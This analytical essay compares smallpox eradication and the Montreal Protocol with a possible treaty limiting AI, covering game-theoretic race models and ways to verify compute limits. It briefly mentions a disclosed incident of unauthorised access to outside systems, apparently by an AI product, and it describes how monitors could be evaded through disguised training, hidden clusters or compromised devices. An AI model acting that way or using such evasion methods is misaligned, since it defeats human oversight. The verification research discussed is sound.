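- b is the cost of one infection.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government marks down future costs and benefits.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of domestic transmission. At α = 1 no infection comes from abroad, and at low values nearly all of it does.

Under some conditions the model has two stable outcomes, meaning that no country can do better by changing its policy alone. In one, every country vaccinates a little or not at all, and the disease persists. In the other, every country eliminates the disease and all of them can stop vaccinating for good. Each country prefers the second outcome but will work towards it only if it expects the others to do the same. Barrett calls this a coordination problem, and assurances are enough to solve it.

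Under other conditions, the last country with the disease will not eliminate it, even though the world would gain if it did. That country pays the whole cost of its campaign but counts only its own share of the benefit. It also has less reason to act than the other countries had, because they have made it safer by eliminating the disease at home.

The following example uses Barrett's payoffs, but the numbers are only an illustration and are not his. Suppose the last country will not vaccinate at all unless it goes on to eliminate the disease. Infections then cost it αbR0(1 − 1/R0) per person each year, which is worth that amount divided by r today. Finishing costs c(1 − 1/R0) per person, once. So the country finishes only if

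αbR0 ≥ rc.

If no country vaccinates, people also catch the disease from abroad, and each country loses bR0 per person each year. All countries together therefore gain from eradication if

bR0 ≥ rc.

If R0 = 5, b = 1, c = 10, r = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the last country fails its test (0.25 against 0.5), but the world passes easily (5 against 0.5). Finishing eradication would cost the last country 8 per person and save it only 4, while eradication as a whole saves 100 per person for the same 8. (The units are arbitrary, because Barrett scales b to absorb a constant.) Other countries could solve this by paying the last one slightly more than 4 per person. If α were 0.5, the last country would pass its test (2.5 against 0.5) and need no payment.

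An α of 0.05 is extreme for a large country, where people mostly infect their neighbours. Even in India, most of the smallpox outbreaks that teams traced had not come from another state. So smallpox was probably a coordination problem at worst. Barrett reaches a similar view by a different route in *Eradication versus control* (2004). India spent about $17 million more than routine control would have cost and gained around $150 million a year, so it had a reason to finish. It had tried alone and failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill.

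Kano does not fit the model either, because its government refused over public distrust of the vaccine. The model is most useful for showing that a country can hold out for sensible reasons, and that outsiders can change those reasons with money. WHO could not have used force instead, because it can make recommendations and publicly embarrass a government but cannot punish one.

### What smallpox eradication was worth, and who paid

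Barrett has published several ratios of benefit to cost for smallpox eradication, and they differ by a factor of five. The 2003 article gives about 90:1. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the ratio at more than 400:1. Two calculations published in between show where most of the difference comes from:

| Year | Yearly benefit | Cost counted | Discount rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
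| 2004 | $1.35 billion | $100 million, international money only | 3% | 450:1 |
| 2006 | $1.42 billion | $98 million, international money only | 3% | 483:1 |
| 2006 | $1.42 billion | $298 million, including what endemic countries spent | 3% | 159:1 |

The high ratios leave out about two thirds of the cost. The 2003 article does not show its calculation, but a yearly benefit of $1.35 billion, a cost of $300 million and a discount rate of 5% would give exactly 90:1. For the world as a whole, 159:1 is fairer than 400:1 because it counts the endemic countries' spending as well as the donors'.

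The benefit is also uncertain. About $1 billion of the yearly total is the estimated lost output of people who died of smallpox, extrapolated from a study of India. The calculation assumes that the losses of 1967 would have continued forever, although some countries were already eliminating the disease without the campaign. But the benefit would have to be hugely overstated for eradication to have been a bad investment.

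Rich countries had a strong financial interest in paying for smallpox eradication. The United States had no smallpox but was spending about $150 million a year on protection against it, mainly on vaccinating its own people. Ending that expense permanently was worth about $5 billion at a 3% discount rate. The United States could have paid the campaign's entire international cost alone and got back 50 times what it spent. Even if it had given the campaign only a one in ten chance of success, it could have expected to get back five times its money. Yet WHO struggled to fund the campaign until the end, and Sweden had to help cover the shortfall.

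Barrett suggests two reasons why smallpox eradication was short of money. Each donor hoped that another would pay, or thought it unfair to pay for everyone. And the savings were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied for them, though nobody opposed them either. After the failure to eradicate malaria, many officials also doubted that eradication was possible. That doubt explains the shortage in the early years better than in the later ones, when smallpox had already disappeared from most of the world.

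The polio campaign tried to correct both faults by calculating a fair share for each donor and by working with Rotary International, a network of service clubs. Rotary gave more than $500 million and pressed governments to contribute. The campaign succeeded only in part. Of 22 rich countries in the main group of aid donors, seven gave at least their share, nine gave less and six gave nothing.

Eradication still has one advantage over control in raising money. A rich country that has already eliminated measles gains almost nothing when a poor country reduces its cases, but if measles disappeared everywhere, the rich country could stop vaccinating. A limit on AI that must last indefinitely offers no such saving. Governments would have to keep paying for inspectors and giving up whatever benefits the limit ruled out, so they would need some other reason to stay.

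### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have benefited from the ozone layer's recovery while selling CFCs to anyone who still wanted them. To prevent this, the negotiators restricted trade with non-members. From January 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members. In 1993 they also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member was exempt from these bans only if it showed that it met the treaty's limits.

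In Barrett's model, each country that vaccinates reduces the threat of disease to the others and so weakens their reason to act. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules instead made staying out more expensive as membership grew, because each new member was one fewer country that outsiders could trade restricted goods with. For this to work, the large markets had to be inside from the start. The treaty took effect in 1989 only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in early 1992, a year before the ban on importing products containing those chemicals from non-members began.

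Developing countries objected that they had used few CFCs and done little of the damage, but would have to pay more for refrigerators. The original treaty allowed countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year to delay applying the limits by ten years. This postponed the cost but did not remove it, and China and India, which expected to make many refrigerators, stayed out.

In June 1990 the parties met in London and set up what became the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it according to a fixed scale, and it covers the extra cost of changing to other chemicals. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. The parties agreed on $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to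 close their CFC production in stages by 2010, releasing the money in instalments as they did so.

According to the Multilateral Fund, the parties decide every three years how much to pay into it. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that in October 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest sum so far. Much of that money is for replacing HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat estimates $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. The rising cost, almost 40 years after the treaty was signed, is another sign that the parties are still controlling the problem.

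The parties also used money to keep members in. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Expelling Russia would have left its CFC factories running. The other parties instead restricted its exports and arranged finance for closing the factories, which Russia closed by the end of 2000.

The effects of the trade rules and the Fund are hard to separate because countries faced both at once. The timing suggests that the Fund mattered more for China and India, which joined the treaty within two years of the Fund's creation. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. The smallpox campaign never had a fixed scale of contributions like the Fund's, and its director had to appeal for donations.

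Governments could copy both measures for AI. They could refuse to sell chips or computing services to states outside an agreement. That would be a serious threat to most countries, but a much weaker one to the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI computing power, or to China if it builds its own supply chain. Those two would need other reasons to join.

### When a holdout gains by racing

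No country gained anything from having smallpox, but a state that keeps developing AI while others pause might gain wealth and military power. Critics of a ban think this makes a pause impossible. After public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, objected that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

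*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pause can be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

They consider two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, with terrible consequences for both. One that pauses and wins has no such risk, but it develops more slowly. The choice depends on four variables:

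- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, even a small lead almost decides the race.

If s is a state's own level of safety (0.85 when racing, 1 when pausing) and s′ is its rival's, its expected payoff is

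P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues plot. Each wins half the time if both make the same choice, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Let C be 5, so that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good. Winning by racing is then worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and losing to a racing rival is worth −0.75. The formula gives one state these payoffs:

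| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state does best by copying its rival, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in Barrett's coordination problem. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust. With the other settings unchanged, it holds for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, both states pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Below 1.6, both race, which they call Preemption. At C = 1, for example, each gets 0.275 when both race and would get 0.5 if both paused, but neither can gain by pausing alone.

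The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs when the states are unequal. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has no other way to win. With C at 2.5, two equal states can keep a mutual pause, but if one has a lead of 0.2, the laggard will race even when the frontrunner pauses. In this model, a country that holds back its rival before negotiating may make the rival less willing to pause. American chip controls could have this side effect, though nobody knows how to measure the real gap between the United States and China on the model's scale.

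How much trust a pause requires also depends heavily on C. At C = 5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 20% likely to pause too. At C = 2, that figure rises to about 79%. Sharing the benefits of AI would also help. If sharing lowered W from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds would drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. But a promise to share is harder to believe than a payment from the Multilateral Fund, because the winner would have to keep the promise after becoming much stronger than everyone else.

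### How far to trust the model

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of researchers, in which 38 to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate for extinction is nearer 5%. The 15% is a judgement, chosen to include other disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. The risk figure also sets how much faster a racing state moves. If it is 5% instead, two equal states need C above about 2.9 before a mutual pause is stable, so the pause becomes harder to start.

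The pause in this model is also less than a ban. When both states pause, somebody still builds superintelligence, with complete safety, whereas a ban would leave both states without it. The model has no payoff for that outcome, so we cannot use it to tell whether they would prefer a ban to a race. It is better evidence about an agreement to develop AI slowly, and only if slow development really is safe.

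Two players may be enough to describe the present, since American and Chinese companies lead the field. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be less stable with more players. If a state has nine rivals and each is 95% likely to keep the agreement, the chance that all nine keep it is only 63%. The same problem would arise within a country whose government could not control all its companies.

I most doubt the assumption that both states fear the catastrophe equally. Suppose one state believes C is 5 and the other believes it is 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does, so the more worried state does better to race too, even though it expects the result to be bad for both. With AI, the weakest link may therefore be the government that fears the catastrophe least.

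A pause that is stable when states agree to it may also become unstable later, because states can reconsider. As Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, a state might pause while extra safety work is valuable, then race once it sees less to gain from more of that work.

### Whether governments can see the harm

Anyone could recognise smallpox, and by the late 1980s satellite maps showed the ozone hole. Governments can act without agreeing on the size of a danger, as they did in 1987, when forecasts of ozone loss still varied widely. But chemists could test in the laboratory the reactions that destroy ozone, whereas nobody can safely test what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do.

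For AI, the closest equivalent to early cases of a disease is smaller incidents, such as the unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. People already worried about losing control of AI will see this as a small example of it, while others will see an ordinary security failure that the company found and can fix. Doctors rarely disagreed so much about a smallpox rash. In this case, the company that reported the problem had also made the product.

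Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried, which would raise C as governments see it. They cite two polls of Americans. In 2023, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity. In 2025, 64% told the Future of Life Institute that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The polls used different questions, so they do not show a trend, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. The polls also do not show what people in China think.

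Their evidence from governments is mostly from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in England, and an international network of AI safety institutes. It leaves out that President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Concern among officials can fall as well as rise, so an agreement that depends on it would have to survive changes of government.

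Visible harm does not guarantee that states will act. The harm from smallpox was obvious, but the richest countries had been free of the disease for decades. AI's richest users get large benefits now and face a disputed danger later. A serious accident might make that danger as obvious as the ozone hole, but governments cannot count on having one that would persuade them to act but still be small enough to recover from.

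## Whether a limit on AI could be verified

In Roussel and colleagues' race model, a state may need to be fairly sure its rival will pause before pausing too. A rival's promise seldom gives that much confidence, so governments would want evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably check.

Checking a limit on AI means answering four questions:

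- Where are the large clusters of AI chips?
- What are those clusters running?
- Has any training run used more computation than the limit allows?
- Is anyone doing forbidden research?

Inspectors can look for large clusters because they are physical objects. They usually need access to a cluster to learn what it runs, and they also need past records to add up the computation used in a training run. Research is the hardest to check, because some of it takes only a few chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in a similar way for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected.

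The earlier campaigns targeted things that people could observe or measure. Villagers recognised the smallpox rash, scientists measured CFC-11 in the air far from the factories, and the IAEA weighs uranium and plutonium. Inspectors can also count AI chips, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance.

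### Counting chips from the factory

Because few companies make AI chips, inspectors could start at the factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a scheme in which inspectors would follow each new chip through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and a registry would record its location. Any difference between the number of chips made and the number installed would need an explanation, as unaccounted-for material does at a nuclear plant.

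Chips made before an agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which public information links 15.7 million to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch had identified the data centres housing the chips in only 15% of cases, though it was looking only for large data centres.

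MIRI explains that a chip could help confirm its location by exchanging messages with several servers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. But today's chips do not protect their secret keys well enough to stop a well-equipped state from faking the replies.

### How conspicuous a secret training run would be

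Suppose a state trains a forbidden model at a secret site. How large the site must be depends on the limit, and proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests 10^25, and Aguirre suggests 10^27. The time a run takes to reach the limit is

T = L / (N × s × u),

where L is the limit, N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and u is the share of that speed the run achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and 40% is a reasonable value for u. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power demand of such a site at about 10 megawatts, so the run would use about 7 gigawatt-hours, as much electricity as some 650 American homes use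 in a year.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | Appearance of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Hard to conceal |

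Cooling equipment makes the 10,000-chip site stand out. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which software examined satellite images of known data centres. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

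Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use about that much power.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not completely rule out hidden clusters of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be hard to conceal. A project could also use several smaller sites, which would be less visible but would probably slow training. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

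Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^27. At 10^25, they would probably expose a rushed project, but a project with 1,000 chips could finish within a year in a building that looked ordinary. At 10^24, they would be of little use. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s, and inspectors would have to find these clusters mainly through chip records and informants.

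### Informants and intelligence agencies

A large secret site needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors who could have found the Soviet programme.

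A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure within the year, while one known to 20 has an 18% chance. The chance per person can be much lower in a closed state. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for well over a decade before its first senior defector left.

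Governments could raise the chance of detecting violations by paying informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

### What a known cluster is running

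Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. They can also confirm that chips are switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort when nothing else gives enough assurance. But cameras cannot show what a running chip is calculating.

The electric current a chip draws can reveal whether it is training a model. During training, a model repeatedly processes data, calculates how to improve and updates its weights, whereas the weights don't change when it is only answering users (inference). For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even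 for models it had not encountered before.

They then disguised training in four ways. For three of these, software developed without examples of that disguise still detected at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, it detected only 48–88%, but adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

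Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave monitoring software recordings of the current a GPU draws during permitted work only. The software raised an alarm at anything that looked different, which is useful because inspectors cannot foresee every disguise. On one Nvidia H200 chip, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

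At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. But the rate is based on one alarm, which is far too little data to establish it. Inspectors could ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands together, but they would still have to test this on a real cluster. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If that recording is faulty, the monitor can miss training without giving any sign of failure. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who keeps adjusting a disguise to defeat it.

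A single power meter for the whole site would be much simpler than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre and finds that training makes its total power draw rise and fall at a regular frequency, whereas inference does not. In a real data centre, the electrical equipment may smooth out part of this pattern.

### Adding up a training run

If the agreement permits small training runs, inspectors need to measure how much computation a run used as well as recognise that training took place. They can calculate the maximum from the number of chips and the hours the chips spent training. But developers can continue training from saved weights months later, so inspectors would have to add up the computation used in all of the model's training.

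Developers could declare their code and data and keep copies of the weights from different stages of training. An inspector would choose part of the run at random, repeat it on hardware that both sides trust, and check that it leads from one saved copy to the next. Only a small sample is necessary. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

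1 − (1 − f)^k.

When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. This example comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, who designed a device to stop operators from rewriting their records afterwards. It would work as follows:

1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It calculates a fingerprint of the data that pass through, a short code that would be different if the data were different.
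2. The inspectors store the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data.
3. Later they choose some fingerprints and ask the operator for the original data, which the operator has had to keep.
4. A secure facility confirms that the data match the fingerprints and repeats the computation without showing the contents to the inspectors.

Each side can watch the device through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor that the other made. The device would make it hard to take the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not directly detect the work. Some hidden information could still get through. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a large cluster could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, though making the models' answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

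Sensors that measure the chips' electricity use can help show whether the records are complete, because the declared work has to account for that electricity. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. It is closer to the IAEA's bookkeeping than to a search for forbidden programs.

Inspectors could try to make large training runs impractical instead of measuring them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would slow training while still allowing much ordinary use. Inspectors would then have to check cables and switches as well as software. MIRI warns that better methods of training across separate sites would weaken such a limit.

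AI hardware could also track its own use. In *Part III* of a study of hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding a second processor in a sealed case to report what the AI chip had done or enforce agreed rules. Two rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would thoroughly test perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

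### Research that needs few chips

MIRI's draft treaty also bans some research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine its limit on computation. Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. An idea that one researcher explains to another may leave no physical trace.

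Most of the 28 checks therefore concern people and organisations. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them and work full-time inside AI companies, as regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could screen the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce research on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative.

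Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret group would eventually want a large cluster to test its ideas. If inspectors reviewed the code of every run on the large monitored clusters, they might notice an undeclared method. A group with its own hidden data centre could avoid this review. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems could do the research.

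### Whether the checks could be ready in time

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the hardware mechanisms that are ready to use serve for monitoring or administration, while those a treaty needs most are still in research and development. Methods that do not depend on special hardware are further along:

| Method | What it helps to establish | State in 2026 | Basis |
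|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of new chips | Location | Technically feasible | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Satellite images | Location | Reliable only above about 10 MW | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| On-site inspection | Location, chips switched off | Could begin almost at once | MIRI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All four questions | Easy to set up, but success is uncertain | Baker and colleagues |
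| Current sensors | Type of work | Tested on a single chip | Kimpson |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Accuracy of records | Design only; a demonstration might take a small team a few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Meters built into chips | Size of a run | In research and development | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

Optimists argue that this is a sufficient starting point. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that needs simple monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility for confidential tests. It finds that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, though some would require major investment. Chips are also replaced quickly, which would help checks built into new ones to spread.

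Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, devices on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Three independent layers that each caught 70% of violations would together catch 97%. But a government that controlled both the site and its staff could weaken several layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

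Intrusiveness may be a bigger obstacle than technology. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons treaty, partly because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information, and an AI company's code and weights are even more central to its business. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that states will not accept checks as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons because they give AI security a lower priority, though this could change. Scher adds that governments could use some of the checks on researchers for surveillance or political repression.

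Delay also makes verification harder, because algorithms keep improving. If efficiency triples each year, a project that now needs 10,000 chips for a month will need about 1,000 in two years. Satellites would then probably not detect it, and this could happen before inspectors had installed sensors in most data centres.

Governments could probably verify a limit on large, declared data centres within a few years if they started soon and accepted intrusive inspections. They are much less likely to be able to verify that nobody is using a small hidden cluster or doing forbidden research, and both will matter more as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences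 before those abilities spread.

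## Smallpox virus after eradication: stocks and synthesis

When smallpox stopped spreading in 1977, laboratories around the world still had the virus in their freezers. Two governments still keep it. Scientists have learned to build a closely related virus from published genetic information, so destroying the last samples would no longer guarantee that smallpox could never return.

### The Birmingham infection

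Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, less than ten months after the last natural case, in Somalia. She died on 11 September. She had worked one floor above a laboratory where Henry Bedson's team studied the virus, and tests matched her infection to a strain the team had been handling. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Bedson took his own life while Parker was in hospital.

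An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through an air duct. When the authorities prosecuted the university over safety, experts disagreed about the duct, and the court acquitted the university. Nobody has established how Parker caught the virus. She had last been vaccinated against smallpox 12 years earlier.

An outbreak in London in 1973 had been a warning. A laboratory technician caught smallpox at work and was admitted to an ordinary hospital ward, where two people visiting the patient in the next bed became infected and died. After the 1978 Birmingham outbreak, laboratories found it much harder to justify keeping the virus. Meyer and colleagues record no case of smallpox anywhere since that year.

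### Gathering the virus into two places

In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories told WHO that they held variola, the smallpox virus. WHO asked them to destroy it or send it to one of a few approved centres. By 1984 only two official collections remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to VECTOR, a research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia.

WHO had to rely on what laboratories declared, and some laboratories did not know what they had. In 2014, staff at an American government site in Bethesda, Maryland, found 16 forgotten, decades-old vials. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that six contained variola and that all six were still infectious. One strain was new to science. The laboratories destroyed the samples in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. The same year, South Africa destroyed fragments of variola DNA that it had kept for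 three decades after giving up the virus itself.

Inspectors cannot account for a virus the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. A laboratory can grow more virus from a tiny sample, so complete records would not prove that nobody had kept a vial. The Bethesda find shows that freeze-dried virus can survive in storage after everyone has forgotten it is there.

### The postponed destruction

In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date for destroying both collections, but it has never carried out the decision:

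| Year | Position of the Assembly |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the virus in June 1999, after a final decision |
| 1999 | Keep it for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep it longer, with no new date |
| 2007 | Review the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Destroy it eventually, but still with no date |
| 2024 | Keep it, and review the question in 2029 or sooner |

The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) still called retention of the virus stocks "temporary" and gave unfinished research as the reason. In 2011 the Assembly agreed to set a date for destroying the stocks once research essential to dealing with an outbreak allowed it. Meeting that condition would end permission to keep the virus rather than lift a restriction. The Assembly did not say how many drugs or vaccines would be enough.

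In 2018 the condition looked partly satisfied. Most members of WHO's advisory committee on variola research thought that developing safer vaccines did not require live virus, except in studies already approved. They disagreed about diagnostic tests, and most thought that developing antiviral drugs still required live virus. They particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which American regulators had just approved. The same regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. Yet in a report for the 2024 Assembly, WHO described further drug development as a long-term task for which the committee considered live virus critical.

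The purpose of keeping the virus has also widened. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page says the committee now agrees by consensus in advising that the virus be kept, both to prepare for smallpox and to help against mpox (formerly monkeypox). WHO's progress report to the 2025 Assembly records that the committee met in November 2024, reviewed proposals for mRNA vaccines and recommended developing more antivirals. The committee wanted laboratories to use as little live virus as possible in work on rapid tests.

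The United States then left WHO on 22 January 2026, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced. In a letter, 20 US senators (2026) complained that the country had lost its say in decisions about both collections. They asked whether the government would still accept WHO's inspections, and whether CDC staff could still join inspections in Russia, as they had before. The government did accept a WHO inspection in Atlanta soon afterwards, from 27 April to 1 May 2026. According to WHO (2026), the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to make further improvements.

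Inspections in Russia have been less regular. The Assembly requires one at each site every two years, but WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none at VECTOR between early 2019 and autumn 2023. The pandemic probably explains part of that gap. WHO inspected VECTOR again in November 2025. WHO has no power to run the laboratories it inspects. In its report on a 2017 visit, it stated that safe storage remained the CDC's responsibility.

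### Whether to destroy the stocks

In 1993, scientists debated in the journal *Science* whether to destroy the remaining smallpox virus. Brian Mahy, Frank Fenner and their co-authors wanted to destroy it, because an escape could be disastrous and researchers could work with its genetic sequence and harmless pieces of its DNA. Wolfgang Joklik, Bernard Moss and others wanted to keep it, because scientists might learn from the complete virus how it defeats human immunity. They also doubted that destroying the official collections would remove every source of infection. D.A. Henderson, who had directed the eradication campaign, favoured destruction for the rest of his life. The American and Russian governments have generally resisted it.

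The danger of an accident is the plainest reason to destroy the virus. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox at either repository since 1984, a period of about 85 laboratory-years. By the rule of thumb used earlier for pockmark surveys, that is compatible with a true rate as high as one infection in 28 laboratory-years. The true rate is probably far lower, because both sites use the strictest level of containment and the Birmingham laboratory did not, but the record alone cannot establish that. WHO's members called for stricter laboratory safety in 2005 after several researchers had caught SARS at work. Proto Thema describes a 2019 gas explosion at VECTOR that badly burned a worker. VECTOR said that there were no dangerous materials in the room.

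Supporters of keeping the stocks have to show that research justifies this risk. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, reports that many scientists think it does. Their best example is the drug tecovirimat. Doctors could not test it on people with smallpox, so regulators approved it based on animal experiments, some of which used live variola in monkeys. But animal results don't reliably predict how a drug will work in people. Trials later found that tecovirimat did not speed recovery from mpox, according to Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn*. The drug may work better against smallpox, but no trial can confirm that while the disease is gone.

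The modern vaccines are a weaker reason to keep variola, because they contain vaccinia, a related virus that any suitable laboratory may hold. Researchers have used live variola to check whether vaccinated people's antibodies neutralise it, which is useful but does not require new projects indefinitely. The two repositories also propose much of the research that would justify keeping their collections, although the committee that judges this research has members from every WHO region.

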